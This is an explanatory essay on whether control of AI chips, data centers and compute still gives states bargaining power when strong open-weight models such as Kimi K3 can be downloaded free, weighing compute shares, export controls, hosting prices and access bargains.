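# Chips, electricity and engineers as bargaining power when AI model weights are free

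## What a country still needs after downloading a free model

Once trained, an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough disk space can download for free. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai.

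A country that is home to a leading AI company could offer its model to friends and withhold it from rivals, but that works badly as a bargaining tool once rivals can download a free model that is nearly as good. The country may still have the chips, data centers, electricity, money and engineers needed to run a model. People disagree about how much power those inputs confer, and much of the disagreement depends on what physically happens when a model answers a question.

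### How a model produces an answer

Inference means running a model to get answers, after training has set its weights. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, units about the length of a short word, and turns each token into numbers. The chip multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token, so a 600-token answer takes about 600 passes through the model.

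Every pass through the model needs the weights, and a disk is far too slow to supply them, so they must stay in fast memory beside the processor while the model is in service. Operators therefore usually run short of memory first. *Where LLMs Live*, a guide from ESIIL, an environmental data science lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, puts a model of 70 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight) at roughly 140 gigabytes when each takes up 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each shrinks the model to 40 or 50 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them, so longer conversations take more memory.

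A chip can serve many users in one pass. After fetching a block of weights, it multiplies the block by the numbers for dozens of users' texts before fetching the next one. Operators call such a group of requests a batch. In a batch of 50, each request accounts for about a fiftieth of the time spent fetching weights, so the same hardware produces far more tokens per hour, though each user waits a little longer. A busy server is therefore much cheaper per token than a quiet one that cost the same to buy.

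### Why the largest free models have two sizes

An ordinary model uses all its weights to produce each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of these blocks for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to *Kimi K3*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

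The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may send the next token to any expert and so all of them have to be loaded. At 16 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 1.4. Moonshot published K3 in a compressed form, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight. Nvidia's Rubin, one of the most powerful AI chips, carries 288 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill more than five of them, and serving users takes additional memory.

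Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs something like 200 billion operations per token. A model with the same total number of parameters that used all of them for every token would need 5.6 trillion, about 27 times as many. Chinese developers have worked hard on this design, and a July 2026 article in the Hindustan Times attributes that partly to the American restrictions that left them short of computing power.

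The saving favors large operators. A single user's requests use only a few experts at a time and leave most of that expensive memory idle, while thousands of simultaneous users keep nearly all of it busy. A ministry with 300 staff has to buy the same minimum amount of memory as a company with millions of customers but spreads the cost over far fewer tokens.

### Three ways to use a free model

A government that has picked an open-weight model can buy chips and run it in its own building, rent chips in someone else's data center, or pay a specialist company by the token to run it, which is called hosted inference. Buying and renting chips both count as self-hosting, because the government decides which model runs and who may use it.

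A country depends least on others when it owns the hardware. It decides where the data go, and nobody else can withdraw the model or change it overnight. Installed chips keep working even if relations with the supplier's government worsen. But the country needs that government's consent to buy the most advanced chips, and again to replace them when they wear out or become outdated. It also depends on the chipmaker for software updates and on the grid for power. According to ESIIL, a single researcher can often get a local model working and a lab can often maintain a small server, but a service for a whole university takes a professional team and tens to hundreds of chips. A national service would take more of both.

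Customers who rent chips don't have to buy them or build a data center, and if they fall out with one data center, they can copy the weights to another. But a government can restrict who may rent to them. Chinese AI companies ran into this in the autumn of 2026. Many had been renting chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such leasing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article from late November, relays a Reuters report that Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) had delayed its releases for lack of chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centers in the region now had spare capacity. The US rule kept willing Chinese customers from renting those idle chips.

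Hosted inference is the easiest option to start but gives a country the least control. The host sets the price and the terms, sees the requests, and can shut the service down. The state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported in October that, according to a Chinese state research institute, the average price of hosted models in China nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026.

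Open weights reduce this dependence considerably, because almost any cloud company can host the same model. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers for Kimi K3. When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to the Hindustan Times. Customers of closed models don't have this choice. Earlier in 2026 the US government tried to restrict Anthropic's Fable model to American citizens, and the model was unavailable worldwide for three weeks, during which customers had nowhere else to buy it. A user of an open model who loses one host can switch to another, as long as that host has chips and its government lets it sell.

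### Who controls the supply of chips

All three routes depend on AI chips, which very few countries can make. Making them involves four layers of work.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads, followed by AMD, Broadcom and Google. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced designs, mostly in Taiwan and partly in Arizona, with Samsung in South Korea a distant second. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and holds the weights, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American company Micron third. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

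No country holds all four layers. The United States comes closest to having a veto, because its export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A chip-holding state is one that can grant or deny others advanced AI chips through ownership, production or export law. By this definition, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan arguably qualify too.

China is building its own supply chain, centered on Huawei-designed Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the coming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin (144 gigabytes against 288), and that memory is about a fifth as fast, at 4 terabytes a second against 19 to 22. The gap in raw arithmetic is far wider, at 2 quadrillion operations a second against 50 quadrillion. The memory figures are probably the fairer guide for inference, because the chip has to fetch weights for every pass. Kimi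 K3's active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so memory speed would limit an Ascend to reading them about 77 times a second and a Rubin to about 420. A country could run K3 on Huawei's chips, but it would need several times as many for the same output, and Huawei would need to have enough to sell.

### How good the free models are

A free model is useful only if it can do the job. At the end of November 2026, the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how long open models take to reach a score that a closed model set earlier. By that measure, on December 3 Kimi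 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models probably trail closed ones by more than three months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared them on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, and eight to ten where they were private. The private figure is more trustworthy because public questions can end up in training data. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the top open model on its index of hacking and security skills. But on one demanding coding test in Moonshot's own trials, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

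Part of the shortfall in security skills is deliberate. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The published model solved 81 percent of the problems on a hard internal security test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unpublished version without the restriction.

How much a lag of several months matters depends on the use. Free models have for some time been good enough to sort a tax office's letters. A military cyber command cares how its model compares with its adversary's, so a lag of half a year may matter a lot.

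Nor is every model with a reputation for openness available to download.

| Model | Maker | Can anyone download the weights? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Yes, since early November 2026 | Large hosts need a separate agreement |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes, since July 27, 2026 | Restrictions on commercial use |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (2.4 trillion parameters) | Alibaba | Yes | Restrictions on commercial use |
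| Qwen 3.8-27B | Alibaba | Yes | Standard open-source license |
| Qwen 4 | Alibaba | No | Hosted access only |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No, as of September 2026 | Meta has promised to publish them |

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software industry analysts RedMonk, is the source for the terms of Alibaba's 3.8 models and Meta's models. It found that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Moonshot followed the Chinese pattern with both Kimi models. Its license for K3.1 Pro requires any company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot first. This would apply to many of the hosts that a country without chips might use.

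Free models could also become unavailable. In July the Hindustan Times reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreigners' access to the country's AI, possibly including downloads. Copies already downloaded abroad would keep working but fall further behind with each new release.

### Access bargains and outside options

In an access bargain, a state accepts limits on AI in return for access to AI or the means of running it. Suppose a state with advanced chips offers a smaller country 50,000 of them if it lets foreign inspectors visit its data centers to check that nobody is training a model above an agreed size. The smaller country will compare this offer with its outside option, which is what it could get by refusing. For example, it might download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it on the chips it already has, order more from Huawei, and buy hosted inference for the rest of its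 needs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 50,000 chips are worth 100 to the smaller country and its best alternative without them is worth 30. It will then accept inspections whose burden is no more than 70. A strong free model raises the value of the offered chips to 130, because they can run it without a license fee. If the country has hardly any chips of its own and nobody else will sell or rent to it, its best alternative stays near 30, and it will accept a burden of up to 100. If it can easily rent chips elsewhere, its best alternative might rise to 110, and it will accept a burden of no more than 20. Whether the free model strengthens or weakens the chip-holding state therefore depends on how easily the smaller country can get chips elsewhere.

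## The case that computing capacity stays scarce and its holders stay powerful

Some analysts expect states that hold chips to keep their advantage, because chips are scarce and one country has most of them. They also think free models make chips more important, because if everyone has roughly the same model, a country's strength in AI depends on how much it can run that model.

### Heim's factories

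Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and policy, made this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* in April 2025, while Washington was still alarmed by DeepSeek's success. He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and told policymakers that this was the wrong thing to worry about.

Heim compared chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with a few old production lines can match a competitor's flagship product but can't build nearly as many. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over more units and has room to try new products. In AI, the flagship product is a trained model. Even American companies had spent only a fraction of their computing capacity on training frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips could set aside enough to train one. It would then have fewer chips left for running the model, for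 experiments, or for a second company at the frontier.

Chinese AI developers have come fairly close to American ones with much less computing power. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese companies had help, including from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

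Matching the top AI labs may get more expensive. Heim expected export controls to have a greater effect as training runs grew. Epoch AI found in 2026 that much of the world's AI computing power was still going to organizations other than the top labs, but thought those labs might take a far larger share within a few years.

### Counting AI workers

Heim asked readers to think of AI systems as employees who work remotely. The nearest thing to one is an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps. The number of agents a country can run at once comes from a division:

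agents running at once = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose two countries run the same free model, one with 10 million chips and the other with 1 million. Those stocks are roughly the size of the United States' and China's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If, to use invented speeds, a busy chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and an agent needs 50 tokens a second to work at a useful pace, each chip supports 20 agents. The first country can then run 200 million agents and the second 20 million. Other speeds would change both totals but not the ten-to-one ratio.

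Now suppose instead that each country trains its own model, which ties up 200,000 of its chips. The richer country loses 2 percent of its agents and the poorer one 20 percent, which leaves 196 million against 16 million, or about twelve to one. Downloading a free model gives the poorer country its 4 million agents back, but it still has a tenth of the richer country's workforce, and further downloads won't change that.

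The division is too simple in one respect, because a chip working on bigger batches produces more tokens in total but fewer for each agent. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measured this by replaying recorded programming sessions on a DeepSeek model and adding agents until they could no longer each get 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. A country short of chips can therefore run more agents if it accepts slower ones. But a country with more chips can do the same, or run fast agents on jobs where time counts, such as responding to a cyberattack.

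### How the chips are divided

Heim's commentary gives early 2025 estimates of 77 percent of computing capacity for the United States and 12 percent for China. That is a ratio of about six to one, although Heim also wrote that the United States had roughly ten times as much as China.

According to the newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI used customs records to trace the chips. The American share is rising, and was 78 percent in the first half of 2026 according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the study. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its chips are on average much weaker than those elsewhere.

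Estimates of China's share of computing capacity depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and leaves out those that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad. In 2025, Epoch AI instead added up the performance of large chip clusters in each country.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | United States | China |
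|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Early 2025 | All AI computing capacity | 77% | 12% |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Chip clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Chips added since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. Including them raises Epoch's 10 percent to just over 12 percent. The 16-fold American lead seems to cover only training, which may be why it looks like an outlier. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* attributes the figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as a comparison of capacity for training AI.

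That leaves less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power for all other countries, and part of that share serves Chinese tenants. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will have around 5 percent in 2031, and the rest of the world outside the United States and China around 11 percent. These countries are the most likely to be offered chips in return for commitments.

Most of these shares rest on raw arithmetic speed, which may understate the American lead in running models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares chips by how many agents they should serve, taking memory and the links between chips into account. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can get only by renting or smuggling, account for most of the difference.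 According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the work, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, should serve as many agents as eight older H200s. In a test with Kimi K3, though, a GB300 reached only about half the speed that Epoch's model predicted.

Older and weaker chips can still be good at inference. Somala noted in *Ban the H20* (March 2025) that the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with export rules, had a peak output 20 percent higher than the H100's because it had more and faster memory. So a country with restricted chips may be much further behind in training models than in running them.

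### Better answers from the same weights

The arithmetic so far assumes that an agent in the poorer country is as good as one in the richer country. That may be wrong because, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out, a model can spend more computation on a question, for example by reasoning at greater length before it answers. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the computation spent per question.

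*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that ten times as much computation per answer can improve results as much as three to ten times as much computation in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. If the two countries in the example have the same number of tasks to do, the richer one can use ten times as much computation on each. By that estimate, its answers would resemble those of a model with three to ten times the pre-training, though both countries downloaded the same file. The gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases.

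Ord also points out that if the best results take 100 times as much computation, an owner can run only 1 percent as many copies. The poorer country's 20 million agents would become 200,000, and a supply that looked ample would be short again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and said that AI would stop working that way.

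Ord concluded that open-weight models would matter only "somewhat" less, and only under one condition. Developers can also use the extra computation during training, by letting a model reason at length and then training it on the results. Anyone who downloads the weights then gets some of the improvement. The benefit is also largest for tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time, and small for tasks such as sorting a tax office's letters.

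### What people use the argument for

The argument closest to Heim's comes from Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense. He writes in Foreign Affairs that the main American advantage lies "not in models but in compute," and puts the American and Chinese shares of compute at roughly 70 and 10 percent. He argues that American companies can therefore bear the cost of answering customers' requests in a way that Chinese companies can't easily match.

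The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, cares more about which country builds the most powerful AI first, so it counts the chips that a single project can gather. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of advanced chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. But Google, probably the best-supplied American company, also had only about 15 percent. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips in one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's total, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American project. The group therefore expects only a modest American lead.

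It also expects chips to limit research. In its model, 1,000 times as much research talent speeds up progress only about 25-fold, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Free AI model weights don't remove that limit. But the group concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s, when China may be making enough good chips of its own.

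Anthropic's *2028* (2026) ties the argument to bargaining most directly. It says a commanding lead would give the United States leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. It notes that serving customers requires chips, as training does, but ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition. Heim thinks policymakers should worry less about model intelligence and more about deployment.

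Anthropic has a financial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, and it asks the government for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described that competition in July 2026. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but the estimate assumes Washington tightens its restrictions, as the company wants. Epoch's figures for current shares of computing power give a ratio of about seven.

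### Uses that need few chips

Even the poorer country in the example has 20 million agents. On the same invented numbers, a ministry that gave each of 10,000 officials an agent would need 500 chips. A state can put its most important work first, and that work may not need many chips.

Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon. They can use a lot of computation on each task, which makes more models good enough for the purpose, including free ones.

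Ordinary uses of AI also need less computing than they used to. An article in Foreign Affairs reports a Stanford finding that models running on local hardware could accurately answer 71 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, a congressional advisory commission on China, argues that open models reduce the computing needed for effective deployment and that export controls do little to stop China from using AI in its factories and collecting data there. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the American advantage would be decisive "if everything boiled down to compute" and the race to artificial general intelligence.

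Heim's side can fairly reply that the Stanford figure counts queries, which differ enormously in size. A laptop can handle a short question, while the programming sessions that Artificial Analysis replayed ran to as many as 200 turns and over 100,000 tokens. Volume also matters in some contests. A country that can search ten times as much software for security flaws will probably find more, and a rival with few chips may be able to protect its defense ministry but not its hospitals.

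The objection still narrows the claim a good deal, because a state that controls chips has little leverage over a government that wants AI only for paperwork and a few secret projects. It has much more over a government that wants AI agents throughout its economy, or that fears a neighbor that already has them.

### Owners who want to sell

Companies own most of the American share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, which earn money by renting out chips. A government that wants to bargain with those chips has to be able to stop its own companies from supplying the other side.

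Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years. According to ChinaTalk, it cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, before the Commerce Department issued its rule on such leasing. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Southeast Asia, the department blocked the sales by returning every application without acting on it.

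The US government can overrule chip sellers when it chooses to. Promising chips is easy because the companies already want to sell them, but threatening to withhold them is harder. The threat works only if the other side believes Washington will keep turning away its own companies' customers for years.

Keeping that up does little harm to data center owners while chips are short and AI companies are rationing their services, because an owner who loses a Chinese tenant can find another. But some already can't find replacements, and owners whose chips sit idle in Asian data centers because of the November rule now have a reason to lobby against it.

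## The case that free weights take that power away

Other analysts expect chip-holding states to lose much of their influence as free models improve. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Any company with chips can then sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price down toward what the model costs to run. Many jobs need only a small model, which will run on computers a country already owns. They argue that a country with those options loses little by turning down more chips, so it won't accept much inspection or restriction to get them.

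### A file that nobody can switch off

The best example is a US government order that cut customers off from Anthropic's Fable model for three weeks. The order, issued on June 12, 2026, barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second closed model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos to look for security flaws. A country running a downloaded model would have kept its access.

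Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands soon called access to the best models "critical infrastructure," according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that governments would now look at models from outside the United States, including Chinese open ones. European governments had worried for years about relying on closed models, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), because the vendor can withdraw a closed model at will and the customer can't inspect its weights.

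Governments can still restrict what people do with a downloaded file. In the summer of 2026, the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that if the United States starts deciding which foreign open models its companies and allies may use, a country that chose open models to escape American control could find those models under the same control. It recommends keeping lawfully obtained weights "together with the capacity to serve them," which requires chips.

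Developers can also change their minds about giving their weights away. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta's license for its Llama models is revocable and that the company can stop publishing models at any time.

### What happens to prices when anyone can be the host

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Frank Nagle is a researcher at MIT and chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. He and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech used data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy the output of hundreds of open and closed models. For May to September 2025, they collected each model's daily token use and its price at every host, and matched each model with its scores on standard tests.

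Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, 87 percent less. Sixteen companies hosted the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. All five sellers of Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price, so having more sellers didn't make it cheaper.

The price gap overstates closed providers' markups because it compares different models, and many of the open ones were smaller and cheaper to run. The study also has no data on hosts' costs, so it can't show directly that they sell near cost. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in log price.

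Nagle and Yue were puzzled that so few customers took the cheaper option. Open models handled about 20 percent of the tokens and earned 4 percent of the revenue, yet they scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on a test of PhD-level science. The average time an open model took to match the best closed one also fell, from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, 75 percent to 67, at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

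For each week, the researchers then simulated moving all of each closed model's traffic to an open model that was both cheaper and higher-scoring, where one existed. Spending fell by about 70 percent. Scaled up to the whole market, that would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market, and other ways of scaling up gave figures as high as $48 billion.

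Nagle and Yue conclude that closed providers have "meaningful market power" that doesn't come from better models alone. Customers may have built software around how one model behaves, may want a large company to hold liable, or may distrust Chinese developers. They may also value qualities that the tests don't measure, in which case the savings are smaller than the simulation suggests. Nagle told MIT Sloan's Brian Eastwood that switching could be costly in the short run (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*).

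Free models can give a government bargaining power even while it pays for a closed one, because it can threaten to switch if it can afford the move. Competition from free models also makes closed models cheaper. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors.

Customers have since moved more of their usage than their spending to open models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put the open share of tokens on OpenRouter at 69 percent in one week in mid-2026. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, the four main Chinese developers of open models had 36 percent of tokens in July but 8.6 percent of spending. Anthropic collected 65 percent of spending there, although customers could switch by changing one line of code, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost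 per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel's explanation is that buyers decide what a task requires before they compare prices.

The newest free models are also much less of a bargain. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, seven hosts offered it on OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That input price was 13 times Nagle and Yue's 2025 average for open models and higher than their average for closed ones.

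Moonshot's license, which makes large hosts sign an agreement with the company, may be part of the reason. The agreement also gives governments something to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat a plain download as information, which the government would have trouble banning. A contract with Moonshot is a business transaction, and Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, argues that the Commerce Department could block it much more easily.

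Even perfect competition removes only the model developer's markup. Nagle and Yue write that open weights allow inference "at only the cost of compute power," and that cost rises for every host when chips are scarce. Global Times reported that hosted prices in China nearly doubled, which fits this pattern, although customers moving to larger models could also explain the increase. A state that restricts chips can therefore make a free model more expensive to use, even if twenty companies compete to host it.

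### Owning the model and its records

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, focuses more on avoiding hosts altogether. In *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, it cites a January 2026 court order in which a federal judge made OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organizations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A government that runs an open model on its own computers decides who sees its records.

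The article also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who argues that customers of closed models not only pay the provider but also teach it about their work through their prompts and corrections.

The hardware has become easier to buy. In May 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia presented a laptop chip, the RTX Spark, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model of about 120 billion parameters. The Atlantic Council argues that most organizations don't need a model that knows everything, and that a logistics company would do better with a small model trained further on its own data. Chip controls aim at data centers in China, so they don't stop another government from building its services on a Chinese model.

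President Xi Jinping has made this part of China's diplomacy. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI and promised to help developing countries use it. A day earlier, 29 countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in the city. American companies have made a similar offer. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described the company's free models as an "incentive" for "swing states" to build on "democratic AI."

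The Atlantic Council concedes that the largest open models won't run on any laptop. Laptops can run smaller models, often distilled from large ones, so a country that wants thousands of agents writing software still needs a data center.

Small models may also stop improving if developers stop publishing the large models used to train them. Alibaba kept its best models closed from late 2025 until July 2026, and has done so again with Qwen 4.

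Owning laptops doesn't free a country from chip suppliers either, since the RTX Spark is an Nvidia product that most countries would have to import. But laptops are much harder to use as leverage than a shipment of 50,000 data center chips, because a government can buy them a few at a time from many sellers and nobody can easily take them back.

### What a refusal costs

The smaller country in the earlier example would accept a burden of up to 70 in return for 50,000 chips. Suppose it already owns 1,000 chips when a strong free model raises the value of the offer to 130. The model also makes those 1,000 chips far more useful. If they can now handle the work the government cares about most, the country's best alternative to the deal might rise from 30 to 90. It would then accept a burden of only up to 40, and would refuse some inspections it would have accepted before.

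A country that wants agents throughout its economy needs far more than 1,000 chips. The free model might raise the value of the country's alternative only from 30 to 35, while the offer is still worth 130. The country will now accept a burden of up to 95, so the same release has strengthened the chip-holding state.

People who think free weights weaken chip-holding states are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that the first few chips bring most of the benefit. That was a fair description of a government's needs when AI mostly answered questions, but it gets less accurate as agents take on longer work, because once agents have finished an office's letters, the office can usually find other work for them.

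Events after the Fable order give some idea of how readily customers leave. When the model returned in July, its daily use on Vercel's service recovered to nearly its old level, but nine in ten teams using it were new to it. Many earlier users had probably settled on something else. Companies that lose a model for three weeks can switch to another if some host has spare chips, but a country under export controls can't count on that.

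### Denying chips to a rival

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that withholding chips has failed even against China, its intended target. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the American lead in models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. He expects withholding chips to speed up China's own chipmaking and leave the United States with "less leverage for future negotiations."

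Beijing has also shown that it can turn chips down. Graylin notes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested none had been sold. But Chinese companies still wanted the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy them and were blocked.

Graylin's figure for the gap is at the low end, since tests with private questions have put it at eight to ten months. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers even though the gap narrowed, because with more chips they might have caught up sooner. Graylin accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited Chinese companies in the near term, that Chinese chips are one or two generations behind, and that most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia chips. He adds that controls might buy time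 in a conflict.

Most countries that might receive an offer of chips are in a much weaker position than China, which can train its own models and has Huawei to design its processors. Kenya or Peru could download the same weights but couldn't respond to a chip ban by building their own chip industry.

### Depending on a company and depending on chips

Free weights end a country's dependence on a single model company, since the country can change hosts and keep using the model even if the developer shuts down. Some ties to the developer remain, because companies that publish weights often keep the training data and methods private. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open models, warns that a Chinese model may deny the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and that retraining it to fix known problems doesn't prove that no hidden ones are left.

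A country can loosen those ties by training the model further. *Thomson* (2026) recommends this to governments and predicts that the original developer will hardly matter after a few rounds, though it also cites evidence that some properties from early training may survive. Further training takes chips, so a country that does this depends less on the developer and more on its chip suppliers.

Several supporters of open models accept that free weights don't end the dependence on hardware. *Sovereign AI* (2025), written with developing countries such as India in mind, argues that a country will find it hard to control its models if its data or computing infrastructure lags. Tan and colleagues call weights alone "inert" because only a small elite has the money, chips and engineers to use them. Tan's group wants governments to pay for public computing capacity.

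The companies that publish the models have the same problem. The Chinese labs that lead in open models are "always complaining about computational restrictions," according to the Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models*. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when it launched Kimi K3 and, according to Interconnected, almost certainly needs other companies' chips to meet the demand.

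## The case that electricity, money and engineers run out before chips do

Both arguments so far assume that chips limit how much AI a country can use. Other analysts think many countries run out of electricity, money or engineers first. Chips need electricity, a building and people who can keep their software working, and all of these cost money. A country that lacks any of these gains little from more chips, so it won't concede much to get them.

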